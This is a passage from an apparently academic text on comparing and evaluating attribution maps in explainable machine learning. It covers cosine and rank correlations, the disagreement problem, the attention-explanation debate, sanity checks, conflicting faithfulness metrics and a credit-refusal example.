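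*Supplementary Materials for Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* describes the vertical axis as the entropy of the softmax output, which is low when the classifier is confident and high when its probability is spread across classes. Other versions plot the probability of the original class. A companion metric, the accuracy information curve, plots accuracy instead. In every version the map only determines the order in which parts of the image are sharpened, so the metric is a form of insertion test. Unlike in ordinary insertion, progress along the horizontal axis depends on image content. Sharpening a patch of detailed fur adds more to the file size than sharpening an equally large patch of clear sky, so it moves the curve further along that axis.

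## Does similarity between methods show which attribution map to trust?

Inter-method similarity compares the maps that different methods produce for the same prediction. Like entropy, it requires only the finished maps. A researcher with five maps might trust the one that most resembles the other four. Whether this is sensible depends on how the researcher measures resemblance and whether the maps could all be wrong in the same way.

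### Ways to measure similarity

The **cosine similarity** of two maps a and b, each with one value per feature, is

Cosine similarity = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σᵢ aᵢ² × Σᵢ bᵢ²)

**Pearson correlation** is the cosine similarity of two maps after subtracting each map's average from its values. Both measures are 1 when one map is a positive multiple of the other, so the overall scale of the attributions doesn't matter. Subtracting the average makes a large difference when all the values are positive. For example, two maps of unrelated, uniform random values between 0 and 1 have a Pearson correlation of about 0 but a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

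**Spearman correlation** is the Pearson correlation between the features' ranks in the two maps. **Kendall correlation** is the share of feature pairs that the two maps put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.2 means that the maps agree on 60 percent of the pairs and disagree on 40 percent. On a large image, most pairs consist of pixels that hardly matter, and their order can dominate both rank correlations. **Top-k overlap** avoids this by counting only how many of the k highest-ranked features the two maps share, but it ignores everything below the cut-off.

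None of these measures uses the positions of the pixels, so two methods that trace the same edge one pixel apart can have a correlation near zero. The **structural similarity index (SSIM)** uses position by sliding a small window across both maps, comparing the average brightness, contrast and pattern inside it, and averaging the results. However, SSIM can be high for mostly empty maps even when they highlight different places. Two maps that are black except for one bright pixel each, in different places, have an SSIM close to 1 because almost every window is black in both.

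The measures give conflicting results even on the four-pixel example. The table uses the usual corrections for tied values and averages the top-2 overlap over every way of breaking the ties.

| Pair of maps | Cosine | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | Top-2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values and occlusion | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Shapley values and gradient times input | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
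| Occlusion and gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.67 |

By cosine similarity, the Shapley map is closer to gradient times input than to the occlusion map. By either rank correlation, it is closer to the occlusion map, because pixel 3 ranks first in both maps. By Pearson correlation, it is equally close to the other two.

Keeping or dropping signs can matter even more than the choice of measure. The maps (0.4, −0.4, 0, 0) and (0.4, 0.4, 0, 0) have a cosine similarity, a Pearson correlation and a Spearman correlation of 0. If the researcher takes absolute values first, as many plotting programs do, all three rise to 1. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) give an example of two explanations with a Pearson correlation of −0.83 but a Spearman correlation of 1.00, because they rank features by absolute size when they calculate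 the Spearman correlation.

Smoothing usually makes maps more similar. Suppose two maps share a smooth pattern, but each also has independent noise with the same variance as the pattern. Their correlation is 0.5. Averaging over blocks of 3 by 3 pixels cuts the noise variance to a ninth and raises the correlation to 0.9. But smooth maps are also more likely to resemble each other by chance. A Grad-CAM map with 7 by 7 cells has only 49 separate values, however large the final picture, so two unrelated maps typically have a correlation of about 0.14, positive or negative, compared with 0.004 for maps with 50,176 independent pixels.

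### What practitioners count as disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies about explanations of single predictions. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees typically looked at the top 5 to 10 features. All but one thought that the values from different methods were not directly comparable, so they looked for differences in which features came top, in what order and with what sign.

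Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The last column of the table gives their values, with k = 3, for two invented explanations of a refused loan. The first assigns 0.5 to bankruptcy, −0.3 to salary, −0.2 to credit score and 0.1 to age. The second assigns 0.4 to bankruptcy, 0.2 to salary, −0.3 to credit score and 0.1 to age.

| Measure | What it counts | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
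| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that both explanations include | 1.00 |
| Rank agreement | As above, but each feature must also have the same rank | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Shared top features that also have the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Shared top features with the same rank and the same sign | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation over a chosen set of features | 0.80 |
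| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs in a chosen set that have the same order | 0.83 |

The same two explanations can therefore agree completely or hardly at all. These scores also need to be compared with chance. Krishna and colleagues applied the top-k measures with k = 5 to COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants with only seven features. Two random rankings of seven features share 71 percent of their top five on average, and always share at least 60 percent. On pairwise rank agreement, random rankings average 50 percent. Krishna and colleagues found somewhat higher values on these two measures than on the others, and the high chance levels probably account for part of the difference.

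### How far do the methods agree?

Nieradzik and colleagues calculated Pearson correlations between the maps of many methods on 1,000 ImageNet images to show why their perturbation test was needed. The average was 0.48 for the network ResNet-50 and 0.22 for ConvNeXt-tiny. For a single pair of maps, a correlation of 0.48 means one map accounts for 23 percent of the variance in the other, and 0.22 means 5 percent. The averages also depend on which methods are compared. Grad-CAM has many close variants, and adding more of them would presumably raise the average without changing how well the maps describe the network.

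Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared five methods on text in *Order in the Court*: LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. DeepLIFT passes credit backwards through the network like LRP, but measures each neuron's activity relative to its activity on a baseline input. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP approximate Shapley values, and are based on integrated gradients and DeepLIFT respectively. They explained 500 predictions from each of five datasets, and left out comparisons between each SHAP variant and the method it is based on. The Kendall correlation between methods averaged 0.43 for a small recurrent network and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer. A correlation of 0.11 means that two methods put a pair of words in the same order about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

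Part of this disagreement concerns words that readers would ignore. In a later paper, *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) show a film review for which the average Kendall correlation between methods was 0.01, although the highlighted versions look broadly alike and almost all of them mark the word "technically". Comparing only the top k words would help, but they point out that no systematic way of choosing k works across models and datasets.

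On the COMPAS data, Krishna and colleagues found that the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but neither method in one pair agreed with either method in the other. This is the distinction between local and global attributions that Ancona and colleagues illustrated with the two investments. The gradient and SmoothGrad are local and the other two are global, so the pairs can disagree without any of the methods being wrong.

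On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 with large regions as features, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 with pixels as features. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement depends on how finely one divides the image. That is plausible, but the two pairs differ in their methods as well as their features. LIME and Kernel SHAP both fit a linear model to the outputs for partly masked inputs and differ mainly in how they weight those inputs, so they should agree more than most pairs of methods, whatever the features.

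Practitioners have little basis for choosing between methods that disagree. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and engineers. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67 percent of the disagreements in which it appeared and gradient times input in 7 percent. They usually based their choice on the method's theory or publication date, a better match with intuition, or a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Of the 14 who had encountered such disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

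### The case for agreement as evidence

When two attribution methods agree, their shared answer is more credible than either method's answer alone, provided that their errors are independent. Suppose that an image has 49 regions, and that each method finds the most important region 60 percent of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the other 48 regions, they agree on the right region in 36 percent of cases and on the same wrong one in only 0.3 percent. When they agree, they are therefore right 99 percent of the time. Comparing the methods this way requires neither the true importances nor altered images.

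Averaging maps has a similar justification. If k maps measure the same thing and their errors are independent and equally large, their average has 1/k the error variance of a single map. Schwarzschild and colleagues cite several attempts to make explanations more stable by combining maps.

Both arguments fail when the methods share errors. If the second method is a copy of the first, the two always agree but are still right only 60 percent of the time. If the methods find the right region independently, but each highlights the same sharp edge when it misses, the region they agree on is right 69 percent of the time, not 99. If the errors of any two maps have a correlation of 0.5, averaging can't reduce the error variance below half its original value, however many maps one adds.

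Averaging maps also requires that they measure the same thing. The average of the three four-pixel maps is 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0. These maps had no noise for averaging to cancel. The average gives pixels 1 and 2 different values although the model treats them alike, and its values sum to 0.8 although the model's output is 1.

### How independent are the methods?

Some methods with different names do the same calculation. LRP and gradient times input both pass a signal backwards through the network, but they multiply it by different factors at each nonlinearity. If z is the value that enters a neuron's nonlinearity and h(z) is the value that leaves it, gradient times input uses the slope h′(z), and the ε-version of LRP uses the ratio h(z)/z, ignoring the small stabilising term. For a ReLU, both factors are 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative, so the two methods give the same map for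 ReLU networks.

They differ for other nonlinearities. For a sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, the slope is never more than 0.25, but the ratio is about 50 at z = 0.01. Ancona and colleagues found that this version of LRP did not produce meaningful maps for sigmoid networks, and they suspect such ratios are the reason.

DeepLIFT uses a third multiplier, the average slope between the baseline and the actual value. Ancona and colleagues prove that, with a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT gives the same map as LRP if the network has no additive biases and every nonlinearity is zero at zero. A ReLU network without biases meets these conditions. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also gives this map, because scaling the input up or down in such a network doesn't change the gradient. Matching maps from gradient times input, LRP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients on such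 a network are therefore only one piece of evidence, not four. In ordinary networks, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients match only approximately, but Ancona and colleagues found very high correlations between them, except when the network multiplies signals together.

Methods that are not equivalent can still share a fault. Ancona and colleagues report that on Inception V3, a large image network, all the gradient-based methods they tested often got the signs of the attributions wrong and gave noisy maps. Several of these methods also multiply by the input, which makes their maps alike whatever the gradients are. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers instead of gradients, the structure of the image dominated the result, especially for images with many black pixels.

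The effect can be large. Suppose four-fifths of the pixels in a picture of a digit are 0 and the rest are 1. Multiplying the picture by two unrelated sets of random numbers between −1 and 1 gives two products whose Pearson correlation is about 0. Taking absolute values raises the correlation to about 0.71, only because both products are 0 wherever the picture is black.

Choosing the map that most resembles the others also favors methods that are similar to other methods in the comparison. In the four-pixel example, the Shapley map has the highest mean cosine similarity to the other two maps. Adding a second copy of the occlusion map, perhaps from another program that uses a different name for the method, moves occlusion from last place to first.

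| Map | Mean similarity, three maps | Mean similarity with a second occlusion map |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | **0.747** | 0.727 |
| Gradient times input | 0.682 | 0.639 |
| One-at-a-time occlusion | 0.620 | **0.747** |

Adding a copy of a method to the comparison provides no new information about the model. A researcher could remove exact copies, but there is no obvious way to weight methods that partly duplicate each other, such as DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, and the right weights would differ from network to network.

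### The dispute over attention

The best-known argument about agreement between methods concerns attention, a mechanism in text models. An attention layer gives each word a weight and passes on a weighted average of the words' representations. The model already computes these weights for every prediction, and they look like an attribution map, so many researchers presented them as explanations.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights in recurrent networks with gradient-based scores and with leave-one-out scores, which occlude one word at a time. The correlations were mostly weak. They also found that very different attention weights could leave the prediction almost unchanged. They concluded that attention is not explanation, although they acknowledged that gradient and leave-one-out scores were themselves insufficient for interpreting a model.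 They used these scores anyway because each has a known meaning.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, mainly criticized the experiment with alternative weights because it changed an already trained network's attention separately for each text, without testing whether training could have produced those weights. When they trained whole networks to have different attention, the weights differed less from the originals. According to Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, they accepted the comparison with other scores as valid. They noted that the gradient and leave-one-out scores correlated well with each other, which made the low correlation with attention look more like a fault of attention.

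Other researchers then began to treat agreement as a goal. Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), for instance, modified a recurrent network so that its attention correlated better with integrated gradients, and presented this as evidence of greater faithfulness. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) asked why use attention as an explanation when attribution methods exist for that purpose.

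Neely and colleagues argue against ranking methods by their agreement with an established one, because this assumes that the established method is close to an ideal ranking, which nobody has shown. There may be no single ideal, since a list of importances captures only part of what a model does and several lists may be equally faithful. For example, if two words contradict each other, it is unclear which should rank higher. If low agreement proved a method wrong, their own results would imply that at most one of the five attribution methods was nearly right for DistilBERT.

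Their figures contain an even more awkward result. The table gives each method's mean Kendall correlation with the others on DistilBERT, averaged over the five datasets. "Attention rollout" combines the attention weights from all layers into one score per word.

| Method | Without the related SHAP pairs | With the related SHAP pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | **0.17** | 0.17 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.13 | **0.21** |
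| Integrated gradients | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| LIME | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Grad-SHAP | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Deep-SHAP | 0.11 | 0.19 |

If agreement measured quality, attention would be the best explanation in the left-hand column, ahead of all five attribution methods. Including the two pairs of related methods drops attention to fifth place, which shows that the reversal in the four-pixel example also occurs in real data.

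Jain and Wallace's findings are still useful despite this objection. A leave-one-out score is the exact effect of removing one word, so a weak correlation with it shows that attention is a poor guide to that effect in their networks. We can conclude this without an ideal explanation to compare against. But the correlation doesn't show that attention explains nothing, or that a version of attention with a higher correlation is more faithful in general.

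Disagreement is also informative when two methods are meant to estimate the same quantity. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, yet their average Kendall correlation on DistilBERT was 0.09. If they use the same baseline, at least one must be a poor approximation. Neely and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the two are not interchangeable.

Their recommendations are less convincing than their criticism. In 2021 they advised practitioners to use diagnostic tests of a method's quality. In 2022 they suggested also checking whether the explanations match human intuition. This check would favour plausible maps, which may not be faithful.

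### Comparing a method with itself

Adebayo and colleagues used similarity for a different purpose in their sanity checks. They compared one method's maps before and after changing the model, and low similarity was the good result. If a map stays the same after the network's learned weights are erased, it can't have depended on those weights.

Besides randomising the weights from the top layer downwards, they randomised one layer at a time. In another check, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 percent of the labels. Such a network can't have learned what a digit looks like, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

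The result depends on the similarity measure, as it does when comparing methods. Adebayo and colleagues used Spearman correlation with and without absolute values, SSIM, and a correlation between the directions of the edges in the two maps. Integrated gradients and gradient times input pass by Spearman correlation with the signs intact, which fell to zero, but fail by the other three measures, which stayed high.

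Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing the randomisation test, but its SSIM on Inception V3 was high throughout, close to that of guided backpropagation, which fails. Grad-CAM maps are smooth and often have large empty areas, and both features may keep SSIM high even when the marked region changes.

A method can also pass this check because its output is random. If a method returned new random numbers every time, its maps from before and after any change to the network would have a similarity close to zero, which is a perfect result. Noisy methods have the same advantage to a lesser degree, because noise lowers the correlation. The check can therefore expose a method that ignores the model, but passing it doesn't show that a method describes the model correctly.

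Failing the test may not be conclusive either. Chaszczewicz reports a criticism by Yona and Greenfeld (2021), who argue that the result depends on the combination of method, network and task. A convolutional network responds to edges even with random weights, and a picture of one digit on a black background contains little else to respond to. Similar maps from trained and random networks may therefore reflect the simplicity of the task, and the same method might produce clearly different maps on a more varied one. This weakens the claim that a method is generally insensitive to the model, but a user whose task resembles the one where the method failed still can't tell a trained network from a random one by looking at the map.

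### Training a model so that the methods agree

Schwarzschild and colleagues treat disagreement as something to reduce by changing the model. They train a network with the loss

Loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement

where the disagreement is lower when the gradient map and the integrated gradients map correlate more strongly. They combine Spearman and Pearson correlation, usually with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Ranks change in jumps, which ordinary training can't handle, so they replace them with a smooth approximation. The setting λ = 0 gives normal training.

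They tested small networks on three tabular datasets, on bank marketing, Californian housing and electricity. With λ = 0.5 on the housing data, pairwise rank agreement between the gradient and integrated gradients rose from 87 to 96 percent on new examples. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not part of the loss, rose from 56 to 79 percent. Accuracy on the electricity data fell by less than two percentage points, and the networks remained more accurate than a linear model on all three datasets.

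Higher agreement could mean that the explanations had become uninformative. To check this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added columns of random numbers to the data and counted how often one of them appeared among the top five features. For LIME on the electricity data, the rate fell from 11.8 to 9.1 percent, while the rate for a random ranking would exceed 98 percent. For SmoothGrad on the bank data, it fell from 43.1 percent to less than 1 percent. These results are good evidence that the explanations still separate useful columns from useless ones, though the test doesn't show whether they rank the useful columns correctly.

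The training also made the networks more nearly linear, but linearity is not enough to make attribution methods agree. When Schwarzschild and colleagues made networks similarly linear by penalising large weights, agreement hardly improved. Ancona and colleagues proved that their global methods coincide on linear models, but other methods can still disagree. The model in the investment example is perfectly linear, yet its gradient and integrated gradients rank the two investments in opposite orders. A network could satisfy the new loss by relying on a few features so heavily that multiplying by the input no longer changes their order.

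The loss changes the model and leaves the attribution methods as they were, so agreement after such training can't show which method was right about the original network. Agreement between the two methods in the loss isn't independent confirmation for the new network either, because the training forced them to agree. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that better consensus doesn't inherently make a model more interpretable. They claim a practical benefit, which is that the choice of method matters less when the methods agree, but this is true even if all of them are wrong.

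## Why do the metrics rank the same methods differently?

The table collects scores from earlier sections for the four-pixel example. Mean similarity is each map's average cosine similarity to the other two.

| Map | AOPC (high is good) | Insertion (high is good) | Single-pixel correlation (high is good) | Attribution entropy (low is good) | Mean similarity (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
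| Shapley values (S) | **0.56** | 0.68 | 0.58 | 1.57 | **0.747** |
| One-at-a-time occlusion (O) | 0.48 | 0.64 | **1.00** | **0** | 0.620 |
| Gradient times input (G) | 0.42 | **0.72** | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.682 |
| Order, best to worst | S, O, G | G, S, O | O, S, G | O, G, S | S, G, O |

Three maps can be ranked in six ways, and the five metrics each produce a different one. Every map ranks first on at least one metric and last on at least one other.

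Entropy and similarity don't measure faithfulness, so some conflict is unsurprising. But the three perturbation scores, which are meant to measure it, also disagree with each other. Noise can't explain this, because the model in the example is a known formula and all the scores are exact.

### One network, 10,000 images

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, looked for such conflicts in a trained network. The true importances were unknown, so they couldn't check whether the metrics were valid. They checked reliability instead, using statistics that psychologists use to assess their tests. They argue that a metric must give consistent results to be valid, although consistent results don't prove that it measures the right thing.

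They trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with 86 percent accuracy, and scored maps for all 10,000 test images. The maps came from four methods: the absolute value of the gradient, gradient times input, Deep-SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, which is related to LRP but gives only positive values. They added an edge detector for comparison. The metrics were the single-pixel correlation, estimated from 100 pixels per image, and AOPC over the first 100 single-pixel removals in MoRF and LeRF order. They ran each test once with pixels replaced by the dataset mean and once with pixels replaced by random colours.

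In MoRF order with the mean as the replacement value, gradient times input came first, and the gradient and deep Taylor decomposition were level. With random colours, Deep-SHAP came first, and the gradient was ahead of deep Taylor decomposition. In LeRF order, the replacement value did not change the ranking, which was roughly the reverse of the MoRF one. Gradient times input came last, and the edge detector had the best score.

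Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes for the reversal:

- *Flat areas.* An edge detector gives low values to large areas of even colour. Painting such an area with the dataset mean removes little that the network needs, so the output stays high and the LeRF score is good. In MoRF order the same map does badly, because painting over all the pixels along an edge changes the contrast there but leaves an edge.
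- *Negative values.* Gradient times input and Deep-SHAP mark some pixels as evidence against the class, and LeRF removes those first. Removing them should raise the output, but the network classified 59 percent of the images with a confidence above 0.99, which leaves almost no room for a rise. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of 0.8 or less, both methods did better than a random order. On the full set they did worse.

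They then asked whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order on every image. Their measure was Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the rankings of several judges:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement between the judges and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if all the judges give the same ranking, about 0 if they rank at random, and negative if they disagree more than expected by chance. Alpha is −0.12 when the judges are the five metrics in the four-pixel table.

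Tomsett and colleagues took one metric at a time, ranked the methods separately on each image, and used alpha to measure how well the rankings agreed. With so many images and no tied ranks, alpha is almost exactly the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from pairs of images.

| Metric | Mean, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector | Mean, without edge detector | Random colours, without edge detector |
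|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| AOPC, MoRF, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| AOPC, MoRF, 100 pixels | **0.48** | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, LeRF, 20 pixels | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| AOPC, LeRF, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value here is 0.48. For comparison, the rankings A, B, C, D, E and C, B, A, E, D have a Spearman correlation of 0.5 and disagree on four of the ten pairs. The 0.48 is partly due to the edge detector, which consistently ranked near the bottom in the MoRF test. Among the four real methods, the value is 0.37.

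But a low alpha doesn't necessarily mean the metric is flawed. If Deep-SHAP really describes the network best on some images and gradient times input does on others, a perfect metric would also rank them inconsistently. Tomsett and colleagues found that scores depended on the class. Maps of frogs, for example, generally had better MoRF scores and worse LeRF scores than maps of other classes. The researchers acknowledge that the model, the method and the metric are too closely linked to say where the inconsistency comes from.

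A low alpha also doesn't make an average over many images unreliable. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in psychometrics, the average ranking over k images has a reliability of kα / (1 + (k − 1)α). Even at the lowest alpha in the table, 0.04, about 216 images give a reliability of 0.9, and 10,000 images give more than 0.99. A researcher can therefore get a stable answer about which method scores best on average, though a doctor can't rely on that average to decide which of two maps to believe for one scan.

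Tomsett and colleagues limit their conclusion to one model and one task. They present the results as an example of how such metrics *can* be unreliable, and advise users to run the same checks on their own data and models.

### Do the metrics agree across images?

Later studies compared more metrics, but they calculated agreement in two ways. One is to check whether two metrics give a single attribution method high scores on the same images. The other is to average each method's scores over all images and check whether two metrics rank the methods alike. The results can differ, and only the comparison of average scores shows whether a researcher would choose the same method with either metric.

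For each attribution method, Tomsett and colleagues correlated the scores from pairs of metrics across images. The correlation between the single-pixel correlation score and AOPC in MoRF order ranged from 0.00 for Deep-SHAP to 0.34 for the gradient. The correlation between AOPC in MoRF order and AOPC in LeRF order ranged from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for Deep-SHAP. A high AOPC is good in MoRF order and bad in LeRF order, so the images on which Deep-SHAP scored best in one order tended to be those on which it scored worst in the other.

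In *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023) found the same pattern for insertion and deletion. They evaluated eight attribution methods on ImageNet photographs and aligned the scores so that a positive correlation would mean agreement. On ResNet-50, the correlation was between −0.64 and −0.72 for every method. They concluded that the two metrics reflect opposing ideas of a good explanation.

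The correlations alone don't justify this conclusion, because differences between images could also produce them. The Shapley map of the four-pixel example has an insertion score of 0.68 and a deletion score of 0.44. Halving the model's output on every input would reduce these scores to 0.34 and 0.22. The insertion score would be worse and the deletion score better, although the map, also halved, would describe the model just as well. The two scores would therefore conflict across images on which the model's confidence varies, even if every map were perfect.

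A different experiment by Vandersmissen and Oramas avoids this problem. They blurred the maps from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad and repeated the tests on the same images, so differences between images can't explain the changes in scores. Insertion scores improved significantly, while deletion scores became slightly worse. Blurring also improved SmoothGrad's ROAD score from 0.447 to 0.185 (lower is better), in line with what Song and colleagues found. Another metric, average drop, measures the percentage by which the class score falls when the image is multiplied by the map. Blurring cut SmoothGrad's average drop from 97 to 49 percent.

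The experiment also included the pointing game, which checks whether the map's brightest pixel lies inside a human-drawn box around the object. Its correlations with the other metrics ranged from −0.30 to 0.09. This would be expected if the box marks what people consider important and the network uses something else.

### Do they agree on which method is best?

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues applied 14 metrics to nine attribution methods and three dummy methods (random values, an edge detector and a bright spot in the centre of every image). They used two networks with 2,000 ImageNet images and one network with 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. For each pair of metrics, they computed the Kendall correlation between the two rankings of the 12 methods by average score.

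Attribution entropy and the Gini index, which both measure brevity, agreed almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.97 and 1.00 on ImageNet and 0.94 on CIFAR-10. Two measures of how much a map changes when the input changes slightly, the average change and the largest change, also agreed closely, with correlations from 0.88 to 1.00.

Among the six faithfulness metrics, no pair had a significant correlation in all three settings. The test covered only 12 methods, so it could have missed moderate agreement. After correction for the 15 pairs, even the strongest correlation must reach roughly 0.65 to count as significant. Two metrics that correlate attributions with drops in output did agree on ImageNet, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.73.

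The dummy methods are stronger evidence of a problem. A good faithfulness metric should rank all three near the bottom, but no metric did so in every setting. With ResNet-50, two removal tests ranked random maps highly. Another metric, which checks whether the output rises as the tester adds features of increasing importance, ranked the central bright spot first on one dataset and last on the other.

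### Replacement values and datasets

In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) compared 14 attribution methods on eight datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. Correlations between different metrics were mostly low, but those between versions of the same metric with different replacement values were higher, from 0.54 to 0.92 on ImageNet. They therefore consider such versions largely redundant and recommend choosing one sensible replacement value.

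Stassin and colleagues recommend the opposite. They found that changing the replacement value from black to white, random or uniform values altered the rankings considerably. For some pairs of values, the correlation between two versions of the same metric was below 0.2. Only a removal test that replaces whole patches was stable, with correlations above 0.85.

The two findings are compatible because Gevaert and colleagues correlated scores over images, while Stassin and colleagues correlated average scores over methods. Suppose that switching to random colours adds 0.1 to every AOPC score for Deep-SHAP and nothing to those for gradient times input. The images keep the same order within each method, so the correlation between the old and new scores is 1, but the two methods may change places in the ranking. In Tomsett and colleagues' data, MoRF scores computed with the mean and with random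 colours had a correlation over images of 0.57 to 0.77, yet the best method changed. The advice to try several replacement values is therefore safer for comparing methods.

Which method scores best also depends on the dataset. Gevaert and colleagues compared Deep-SHAP with DeepLIFT, which needs less computation. Deep-SHAP scored better on 60 to 80 percent of ImageNet images for most metrics, but DeepLIFT scored better on a majority of MNIST's handwritten digits for almost every metric. On the larger images, some metrics favored coarse maps, such as those of Grad-CAM, and others favored fine-grained maps. Gevaert and colleagues suspect that the metrics split this way because the maps differ in grain, and the blurring experiment supports this explanation.

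Pereira and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for tabular data. They compared samples that all the models classified correctly with samples that they all misclassified, to separate the effect of model accuracy from that of the data. Explanation quality did not always follow accuracy, and seemed to depend mainly on the dataset's complexity and feature distribution.

Their study also shows how loosely researchers use metric names. One of its two faithfulness metrics is Selectivity, which Pereira and colleagues describe as the same technique that is called Pixel Flipping when applied to images. Stassin and colleagues treat them as separate metrics, in which Selectivity replaces patches and Pixel Flipping replaces single pixels. They found that the two agreed significantly only on CIFAR-10.

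### Measurement error or different claims?

Researchers could explain the disagreement in two ways. Faithfulness may be a single property that current metrics measure imperfectly, in which case better metrics would converge on one ranking. Or "faithful" may not specify what to measure, so each metric tests a different claim about the model. The rankings would then differ even if every metric were perfectly accurate.

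Shanklin and colleagues argue for the latter. An attribution map can be read in more than one way. A list of three important words could mean that the prediction depends on those words, or that those words are enough to produce it. Numbers attached to the words could be predictions of how far the output will fall, or only a ranking. Someone has to choose a reading before any test can show whether the map is accurate.

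They express a faithfulness test as a combination of three choices:

Faithfulness = 𝒜 over ω of [ ℓ(ω) ]

- The **comparisons**, ω, are the altered inputs that the tester sets beside the original.
- The **assessment**, ℓ, gives a value to the model's response in each comparison, such as the drop in output.
- The **aggregation**, 𝒜, combines those values into one score, usually as a mean or a correlation.

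They rewrite eight existing criteria in this form, and each rewritten version ranks every pair of explanations exactly as the original does.

| Criterion | Comparisons | What counts as a good response | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes from a chosen distribution | The attributions predict the size of the drop | Mean of squared errors |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of n features replaced | Larger attribution totals go with larger drops | Correlation |
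| Comprehensiveness | Selected features removed | Large drop | One comparison |
| AOPC | Growing sets of top-ranked features replaced | Large drop | Mean |
| Gap on important features | Noise added to top-ranked features | Large change in either direction | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only the selected features kept | Small drop | One comparison |
| Insertion | Growing sets of top-ranked features restored | High output | Mean |
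| Gap on unimportant features | Noise added to all the other features | Small change | Mean |

Infidelity and faithfulness correlation test whether the attributions correspond to changes in output. Comprehensiveness, AOPC and the gap on important features test whether the prediction depends on the features the map selects. The last three rows test whether the selected features are enough, or whether the rest can change without much effect on the prediction.

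Their four-feature model from an earlier section shows how these claims can hold for different maps. With all the features present, the output is 20. Removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. A map with these four values has an infidelity of 0 for single removals, and its top two features are 1 and 2. But the output is only 1 when just those two features are left, while it is 7 with just features 2 and 3, and 6 with just features 3 and 4. Of the three maps in their example, the one that selects features 2 and 3 therefore has the best sufficiency. The one that selects features 3 and 4 has the best comprehensiveness, because removing them leaves only features 1 and 2, which give an output of 1.

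### A refused loan

As a remedy, Shanklin and colleagues propose justifying the choice of test by the purpose of the explanation. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. The law requires the lender to state the principal reasons, and under the official interpretation of the rules, these must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.

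Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for selecting the reasons. It groups related features into factors and compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their log-odds of default, log(p / (1 − p)), among the factors. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure is equivalent to maximising a version of faithfulness correlation in which the tester replaces random groups of factors with the reference applicant's values. The score is high if the log-odds drop more when the group includes more of the factors named in the notice. This formulation reveals two choices, and the purpose of the notice determines only one of them.

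A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and should help the applicant to qualify next time. Both aims favour a reference applicant who only just qualified. One of the official interpretation's suggested methods uses the averages of applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, although its published illustration uses one who qualifies more comfortably, at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature.

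The remaining choice is how to treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

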